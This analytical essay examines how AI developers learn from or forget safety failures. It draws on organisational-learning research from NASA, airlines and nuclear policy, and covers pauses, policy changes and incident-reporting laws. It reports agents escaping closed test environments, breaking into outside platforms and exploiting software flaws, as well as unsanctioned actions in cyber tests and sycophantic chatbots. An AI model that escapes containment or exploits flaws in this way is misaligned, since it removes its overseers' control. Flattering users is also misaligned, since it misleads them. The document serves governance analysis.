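OpenAI applied the lesson widely in its work on agents. A failure in one security test led it to monitor all training and testing in which its stronger models used tools, and then to add similar monitors to the version of Astra that customers use. It also began training agents to distrust instructions from other agents and to stop when a task is impossible. Astra's system card has sections on obeying restrictions, unintended communication between agents, and whether monitors can detect bad behaviour. OpenAI looked for the agents' habits that led to the break-in, whereas Microsoft had responded to Tay mainly by preparing for similar attacks.

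OpenAI did not apply the same caution to ChatGPT's conversations with vulnerable people. In August, while it was demanding stronger evidence of good behaviour before continuing to train its agents, it launched the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that had done significantly worse on its own test of self-harm conversations. If OpenAI had decided to wait whenever its tests gave a bad result, it would have held back that model too.

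Nye found the same unevenness in the superpowers. OpenAI may consider an agent that escapes control much more dangerous than a chatbot that handles a crisis badly. If so, it has set its priorities by the size of the possible disaster, and its new caution does less for people already at risk from the product.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported incidents in which test versions of their models got into outside platforms. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during cyber tests. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. To judge from this count which company's models are safer, we would also need to know how many tests each model took and how hard they were.

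The companies at first drew different conclusions. In mid-August, just before OpenAI described its own pause, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause as long as people followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of roles, because Anthropic had built its reputation on caution and had once committed to pausing under certain conditions.

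Anthropic was not necessarily being complacent. Its claim was conditional, and a developer that trusts its safeguards has no reason to stop. But OpenAI had also trusted its safeguards until the agents got past them. By the end of the month, Anthropic had also paused some evaluations and training environments and reassigned staff, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. These selective measures would have disrupted less work than halting all training of its strongest models, and they could have been the better choice if Anthropic knew which parts of its work were dangerous.

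In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for a more controlled pace of development and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The essay is weak evidence that the break-ins changed his beliefs, because he had already signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. The break-ins may only have prompted him to publish views he already held.

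His promise of embedded evaluators could be much more informative than the essay's argument. They could see internal messages and failed tests at Anthropic that outsiders usually miss. Their value would depend on whether they can choose what to examine, publish without permission and delay a run they think is dangerous. OpenAI's restrictions on METR and Redwood in August show how much a narrow brief can leave out, since an evaluator who may look only at one week, or only at the models, can't report on how the company reacts to bad news.

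On the six tests, Anthropic's record gives less evidence of changed beliefs than OpenAI's. Anthropic gave up some work and has offered outsiders a place from which they could check its private record. But it has not publicly held back a finished flagship model for misbehaviour, as OpenAI did, so its record does less to rule out the possibility that it changed its procedures and kept its priorities. A developer that had expected such failures and planned for them would leave the same kind of record.

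Meta reported that its models had also escaped from closed environments during internal testing. Models from both Meta and Google behaved in similar ways in tests run by a contractor, Irregular. When a contractor builds the test, the developer can easily blame the contractor for leaving a security flaw, and it may be right. OpenAI could likewise have blamed the flaws in the outside software its agents exploited. It also asked why the agents had tried to exploit them, which led it back to its own training. Repairing the contractor's test environment would be only a product fix, and the model would still behave the same way in its next task.

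The tests of cost, persistence and decision rights are hard to apply to Meta and Google, because neither company publicly stopped its main training over the break-ins. Companies that say less publicly may have learned as much as OpenAI, but outsiders have less reason to think so.

### How much should the pauses count?

OpenAI says its beliefs changed. In a September policy statement, it wrote that confidence in safety "must increasingly set the pace of AI progress". The company made this claim while it was raising money and both it and Anthropic were preparing to go public. Investors would have wanted to hear that OpenAI had its agents under control.

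A coming share sale complicates the evidence. It makes delaying a product more expensive, because new products raise the price investors will pay, but it also makes a short, well-publicised pause more useful as reassurance. OpenAI put off its listing until the following year, while Anthropic was days away from its own in mid-November. The pressure to launch may therefore have eased at OpenAI while it was at its highest at Anthropic. OpenAI also paused when its main rival said that it didn't need to, which made the pause riskier than it would have been under a common rule.

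The earlier method of weighing evidence also applies here, again with invented numbers. Suppose an observer starts with a 0.30 probability that the July break-in changed OpenAI's beliefs enough to reorder its priorities.

| Evidence | Probability if beliefs changed | Probability if not | Observer's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pause | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Second pause | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
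| GPT-6.1 Astra held back | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The first pause barely changes the estimate, because a company with compromised computers would almost certainly have stopped anyway. The other two decisions change it a lot, but the calculation assumes they were independent. Both came within about a week, after the same escape and under the same public pressure. If the same alarm led to both, the observer should count only one, and counting just the shelving would bring the estimate to about 0.55.

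That range seems about right for the question of priorities. The evidence is much stronger on the narrower question of what OpenAI believes about its safeguards. If the company still trusted closed environments as it had in the spring, it would seem to have little reason to train its best models offline, or to stop a run whenever staff couldn't explain an alarm within half an hour.

It is still uncertain how much OpenAI would give up to reduce risk. Its longest hold on a major training run ended less than six weeks after the discovery of the break-in, and it took about seven weeks to replace the one flagship model it abandoned. These are long delays in an industry that releases new models every month, but each ended before OpenAI had lost a generation of products or clearly fallen behind a rival.

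## What makes a developer's lessons last, spread or fade?

In November 2026 OpenAI still kept its most advanced training off the live internet, a restriction it had adopted after a model escaped in September. But its system cards no longer reported the sycophancy score it had introduced after the failure of April 2025. Companies in older industries also keep some lessons and lose others, and researchers have tried to work out why.

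Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, argue that a serious error leads an organisation to focus more on safety and less on its other goals, but that this effect wears off. They developed the idea from the losses of NASA's Challenger and Columbia space shuttles and tested it on drug companies. The University of Texas at Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* reports that 48 of the 146 companies had a serious error between 1997 and 2004, such as withdrawing a drug for safety reasons. Those companies then applied for fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles on clinical trials, but this caution declined over time.

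A company that goes back to filing patents may have finished its safety work, so the decline alone doesn't prove that the company forgot anything. But the researchers found no company in their sample that was equally good at safety and innovation. OpenAI went through a similar cycle in about six months, from the sycophantic update in April 2025 to the "Code Orange" message in October, a complaint that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users.

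### Why the cheap fix usually wins

Polidoro writes in *Never Again… Until Next Time* that complacency is the most common reason for forgetting. After a long period without serious errors, people come to think another one is unlikely, and their attention returns to new products and sales.

The measurements managers see make this worse. Suppose a safety check delays each of a company's ten yearly launches by two weeks and prevents one serious failure every four years on average. After a year, managers have seen twenty weeks of delay. They have probably seen no benefit, because even without the check the company would have had about a 78 per cent chance of avoiding a serious failure that year (e⁻⁰·²⁵ ≈ 0.78). If their bonuses depend on daily users, they will soon ask whether the check is necessary.

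Competition makes a lesson harder to keep. Nye observed that firms have reason to protect themselves against computer attacks, but only up to a point, because they also have to compete on price. Learning also takes time. Khan and Jacobs report that crises between India and Pakistan followed each other so quickly that some observers doubted whether either side had time to learn from them. A developer that releases a model every month may likewise replace a failed system before anyone has finished studying the failure.

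When employees leave, a company loses people who remember past incidents. At AI companies, growth also makes those people a smaller share of the staff. If a company doubles its staff every year, then two years after an incident at most a quarter of its employees were there when it happened, even if nobody has left. Microsoft also lost some of its experts on long conversations when it spun off XiaoIce.

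Lawyers can also stop a company from writing down what it has learned. If an engineer writes "we should have caught this", the record helps her successors, but a plaintiff may also use it against the company. American aviation partly avoids this conflict because a federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents, and the law bars plaintiffs from using its reports on their causes as evidence in suits for damages. AI developers have no equivalent, and OpenAI wrote its own accounts of its failures while it faced lawsuits or could expect them.

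### Defensive routines

Chris Argyris, who with Donald Schön distinguished single-loop from double-loop learning, spent much of his career studying why capable people fail to learn. *Teaching Smart People How to Learn* argues that skilled professionals have high aspirations and an equally high fear of failure. They try to appear rational and to suppress negative feelings. When asked what they contributed to a problem, most people become defensive and blame somebody else, according to a summary of Argyris's *Good Communication That Blocks Learning*.

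In an organisation, these individual habits can become what Argyris called defensive routines, which protect people from embarrassment or threat but also prevent them from finding out what caused it. A routine starts when somebody sends a deliberately ambiguous message to avoid a confrontation, then acts as if it were clear. Colleagues notice the ambiguity but treat it as off limits. Eventually nobody can even mention that it is off limits, so nobody can correct the original error.

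The Systems Thinker's *Unlocking Organizational Routines That Prevent Learning* describes a company whose managers told employees that the budget had no money for a pay rise. When the employees told the chief executive this, he replied that no such budget existed. In practice there was one, which the managers tried to guess and then used to avoid taking responsibility for their decisions. All of them were acting sensibly, given how they thought the company worked.

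Something similar could happen before a chatbot's launch. Suppose a tester thinks the model is dangerous but knows that the launch date matters to her manager, so she writes that its tone feels slightly off. The manager understands what she means and is glad she didn't say it. After the launch fails, the company investigates and finds that nobody raised a clear objection. It adds a useful test for the fault, but the next tester will still soften her report. OpenAI's account of its testers' doubts in April 2025 is consistent with this story, but equally consistent with the testers having had only a vague feeling.

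Argyris also distinguished the theory people say they follow from the one they actually use. According to strategy+business's introduction to an interview with him, no one ever overturns the theory in use when the two differ and nobody can say so. A developer may sincerely announce that testers' impressions can block a launch while everyone there knows that good A/B test results are enough to launch.

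### How a warning becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a different process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the shuttle that broke apart in January 1986. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints of the booster rockets. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas eroded one of them, which the design did not allow for. Engineers studied the damage, calculated that the seal had enough margin to withstand it, and accepted the risk. When later flights came back with more damage, the engineers took each safe return as evidence that their calculation was right, and they gradually accepted more damage. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that the weather was too cold for the seals, but they had already helped establish that some damage was normal,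 and their managers overruled them.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. By her account, people mostly followed the rules and believed the shuttle was safe to fly. She rejected the popular view that managers had knowingly risked the astronauts' lives.

The two processes call for different remedies. In Argyris's, people know about a problem but can't talk about it, so a company can help by making it safe to speak. In Vaughan's, people openly discuss and document the problem and agree that it is tolerable, so more candour would not help much. The advice at OpenAI in June 2026 to let the agents' test continue looks more like Vaughan's process, because staff had openly reported the message board.

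To resist normalisation, a company needs to set a limit before it knows a test's result. OpenAI launched at least four ChatGPT models after a decline on some test of how they treated vulnerable people, and each time it could point to reassuring results elsewhere. Each decision may have been right, but every launch that causes no visible disaster makes the next decline easier to accept.

Near-misses, in which only luck prevents a disaster, are especially easy to misread. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that managers judge them as successes and so feel safer afterwards. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* gives the example of Southwest Flight 1455, which ran through a fence at the end of a runway in Burbank, California, in 2000 and stopped near a gas station. Its pilots had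 made a steep, fast approach that had worked before despite the short runway.

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, used data from 1990 to 2007 to test whether American airlines learned from near-misses. Airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, and after near-misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near-misses that carried no clear warning.

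Even good data may not show whether near-misses are a sign of danger or of skill at avoiding accidents. In one month of radar records from four airports, no aircraft collided on the taxiways. At Memphis, aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision about once in every 3,300 encounters, and at Atlanta about once in every 12,000. Memphis might have been more dangerous, or its controllers might have been better at moving aircraft close together. A developer has the same difficulty when its agents often test the limits of a closed environment without getting out, because it can interpret the attempts as evidence that the containment works or as practice for an escape.

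### Airlines and rockets

The best-known evidence that organisations learn more from failure than from success comes from rocket launches, where it is clear whether a rocket reached orbit. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* summarises a 2010 study by Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai of more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. Madsen and Desai also estimated that after a year, organisations kept 89 per cent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from successes. If those rates stayed constant, after three years organisations would keep about 70 per cent of what they had learned from failures and about 4 per cent of what they had learned from successes.

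But retaining 89 per cent of a lesson each year still means losing three-quarters of it in twelve years. The Space Review describes an accident that the launch industry repeated after that same interval. After faulty wiring destroyed a Delta rocket in 1986, special teams inspected the wiring of other rockets, ran new tests, and developed tools and procedures to prevent damage. In 1998, the same type of simple fault destroyed another rocket.

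Madsen and Desai found that the size of a failure affected how well organisations learned from it. In 2002, for example, a piece of foam insulation broke off NASA's space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and NASA investigated very little. A few months later, much the same fault led to the loss of Columbia and its crew of seven, and investigators recommended 29 changes. Desai, quoted in *Study shows failure better teacher than success* (2010), advised organisations to study small failures and near-misses instead of waiting for large ones. He also warned that managers often fire the people involved instead of learning from them.

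Airlines have many small failures and very few large ones, so they are a closer match for AI developers. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied American airlines from 1983 to 1997 and asked whether they learned more from accidents and incidents with varied causes or from those with similar ones. They sorted causes into 23 types and measured variety with the formula

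H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of causes that belong to type i. If an airline has four accidents and all of them come down to pilot error, H is 0. If each has a different cause, H is ln 4, or about 1.39. The researchers combined each airline's previous three years, gave recent years more weight, and controlled for the airline's size, age, profits and number of earlier accidents.

Airlines whose past accidents and incidents had more varied causes had fewer of them afterwards. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes across events was associated with about 1.7 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about 4.1. But having had more problems of one type did not reduce later problems of that type, except in accidents with a single cause.

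One airline executive told the researchers how variety among accidents can help an airline learn. His airline had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, mechanics fixed a warning light but forgot to replace the covers on the engine drives, so both engines lost oil in flight. If the airline had considered each accident separately, it would have blamed individual carelessness. Because the accidents were so different, it looked for a connection and found one in its own emphasis on leaving on time.

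This evidence is correlational and comes from an industry with independent investigators, whereas AI developers mostly decide for themselves what caused their failures. They can make varied failures look alike by blaming them all on malicious users, or treat related failures as separate accidents. xAI gave a different explanation for each of Grok's four failures between February and the end of 2025, but it never publicly examined what they had in common. Releasing on time might be an AI company's equivalent of leaving on time. A developer with a hundred small failures can learn a lot from them if it counts them as failures and assigns someone to compare them.

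Developers can't learn everything from small failures. An airline that has learned why its crews hurry may prevent a crash of a kind it has never had, because the same hurry would contribute to it. But a developer can't assume that whatever causes a catastrophe will cause something minor first.

### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

A company can also abandon a lesson deliberately. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company committed instead to publishing a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

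Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that promises by one company no longer made sense when its competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also doubted that a single company could meet the strictest security requirements in its earlier policy without government help.

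Chris Painter of METR told Time that he understood the change but worried that, without fixed thresholds that trigger a halt, danger could increase gradually with no single moment that raised an alarm. This is very close to what Vaughan found at NASA. The old pledge was a limit that Anthropic had set in advance, while the new policy relies more on the company's judgement of each case. The pledge was also valuable mainly because competition would one day make it hard to keep, so competition is a weak excuse for dropping it.

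Still, the change doesn't show that Anthropic had become less afraid of its models. If rivals would take its place, a pause might reduce the danger very little, so a company could give up the pledge without revising its view of the danger. Levy would call this structural adjustment. But a company that mainly wanted to protect its revenue would offer the same argument. Dario Amodei's call in September 2026 for the whole industry to pace itself is consistent with Anthropic's stated reasons, but it committed the company to much less than the old pledge had.

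OpenAI had prepared for the same situation in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. The revised framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says that before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

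These conditions make the clause stricter than permission to match a rival's lower standards. The public announcement is probably the most useful condition, because outsiders would know that OpenAI had lowered its standards. But OpenAI judges whether it has met the conditions, and its safeguards only have to be more protective than the rival's. Suppose, with invented scores, that OpenAI's safeguards rate 90 out of 100 and a rival releases a comparable system at 50. OpenAI could drop to 60 and still be more protective. A third developer with the same clause could then cite both of them. The least careful company would have influenced the others' safeguards without convincing them that the danger was smaller.

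### Do developers learn from one another?

The superpowers learned many of the same lessons separately before they cooperated. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the first American plan for international control of atomic energy as a trick to preserve America's monopoly. Each side then learned from its own weapons tests, false alarms and accidents. Nye writes that more than two decades passed before these parallel views led to formal cooperation, and Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did not jointly declare that nobody could win a nuclear war until 1985. The two governments moved faster where their interests clearly matched. They began to cooperate on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons in the mid-1960s, before they agreed to limit their own arsenals in the 1970s.

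AI developers can read about each other's failures within days, but lessons have spread slowly between them. Long conversations confused Bing's chatbot in February 2023, but OpenAI, which had supplied the model, didn't add automated tests for long conversations until about three years later. OpenAI's release process also still had no test for sycophancy three years after Anthropic had developed one. Meta's engineers, like OpenAI's, found that thumbs-up ratings reward flattery, but they may well have discovered this independently.

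Lessons have also failed to spread between airlines. According to Haunschild and Sullivan, after an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995, which Air France had not made.

Published post-mortems are the easiest way to spread a lesson. OpenAI's two best ones, on sycophancy and on the Hugging Face break-in, contain enough detail for another company to use. Incident databases are less useful because the press reports they draw on seldom explain the engineering decision behind a failure.

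Companies can privately share details that would help attackers or embarrass the company if published. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and in 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. Because these exchanges are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether a warning from one member has ever changed another's launch.

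Joint evaluations can reveal faults that a company has stopped noticing. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it examined from either company, except OpenAI's o3. If Anthropic had thought of sycophancy as OpenAI's problem, it would have learned that its own models had it too. But the exercise covered finished models, and the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests inside the companies.

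The lesson from the break-ins seems to have spread faster than any earlier one, since Anthropic paused some of its work within weeks of OpenAI doing the same. But Anthropic had also had incidents of its own, so outsiders can't tell how much it learned from OpenAI's.

Nye calls learning "lumpy" because large organisations often learn through crises, which become symbols for many different experiences. The Cuban missile crisis was one, and the Hugging Face break-in may become another. A vivid crisis can get the attention of people who ignored years of reports. It can also narrow their attention to what went wrong that time, which may be why OpenAI became more cautious about agents but not about its chatbots.

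Large companies may depend on such outside lessons more than small ones. Haunschild and Sullivan found that the biggest carriers, which flew many types of aircraft, were the only airlines that did not benefit from variety in their own accidents. They improved as the whole industry gained experience, perhaps because of better technology, access to other airlines' findings or pressure from regulators. Google and Microsoft loosely resemble these carriers because they have many different products.

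### What rules can preserve

A law can preserve the lessons of an incident for longer than a company's own procedure, which the company can delete once the people who were frightened have left. If a regulator requires incident reports, the company has to keep records and employ someone to write the reports, even when its executives no longer remember why they mattered. New employees may eventually relearn the forgotten lesson by following the rule.

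By late 2026 governments had adopted or announced several measures of this kind.

| Measure | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents and corrective measures without undue delay | Duty in force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
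| New York's RAISE Act | Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois law | Audits of developers | Audits begin in 2028 |
| White House accord | Signatories promise internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Signed in September 2026; voluntary |

The EU has separate duties for AI systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring. In July 2026 it postponed the main ones to December 2027 and August 2028, which suggests that legislators too can lose their sense of urgency, or at least give in to companies that say they need more time.

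What companies must report depends heavily on how the reporting laws define an incident. California's law covers loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injures nobody might fall under the deception category, but a company's lawyers could argue otherwise. Most of the near-misses that airlines fail to learn from would have no equivalent in these reports. A chatbot that flatters its users would usually fall outside the definition too.

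California also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publicly justify any material change within 30 days. This makes it harder to drop a commitment quietly. But a developer could still weaken its framework, for example by abandoning a pledge to pause, as long as it explained why.

Unlike an accident report, an audit can test, before an accident happens, whether people follow a procedure. Its value will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see. An auditor who only confirmed that a safety committee existed would have found nothing wrong at NASA before Challenger, because the formal reviews took place and approved the risk.

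Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". No court can enforce it, so a signatory that changes its mind risks only criticism and the administration's displeasure.

The Federal Trade Commission has stronger powers because it can demand internal documents. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, so the disclosure can't have prompted it. An inquiry doesn't require a company to change anything, but it could let people outside the company see some of the private record.

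Governments may also need ways to share lessons. On 25 September the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Another exchange between them is due by November. Like the US-Soviet hotline of 1963, the channel would be a change of tactics, since either government could want a quick explanation when the other's AI agents are found in its computers, without changing its beliefs about risk. Nye noted that early steps in nuclear cooperation encouraged later ones even though the two countries remained competitors.

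Rules can also weaken over time. Congress and the executive created the Atomic Energy Commission and a joint congressional committee to keep nuclear technology under civilian control. By Nye's account, commercial interests gradually captured both, and they became more concerned with promoting nuclear power than with regulating it. The government disbanded them in the 1970s. AI regulators will be similarly tempted to put promotion first if they depend on the companies for expertise and have orders to help the industry grow.
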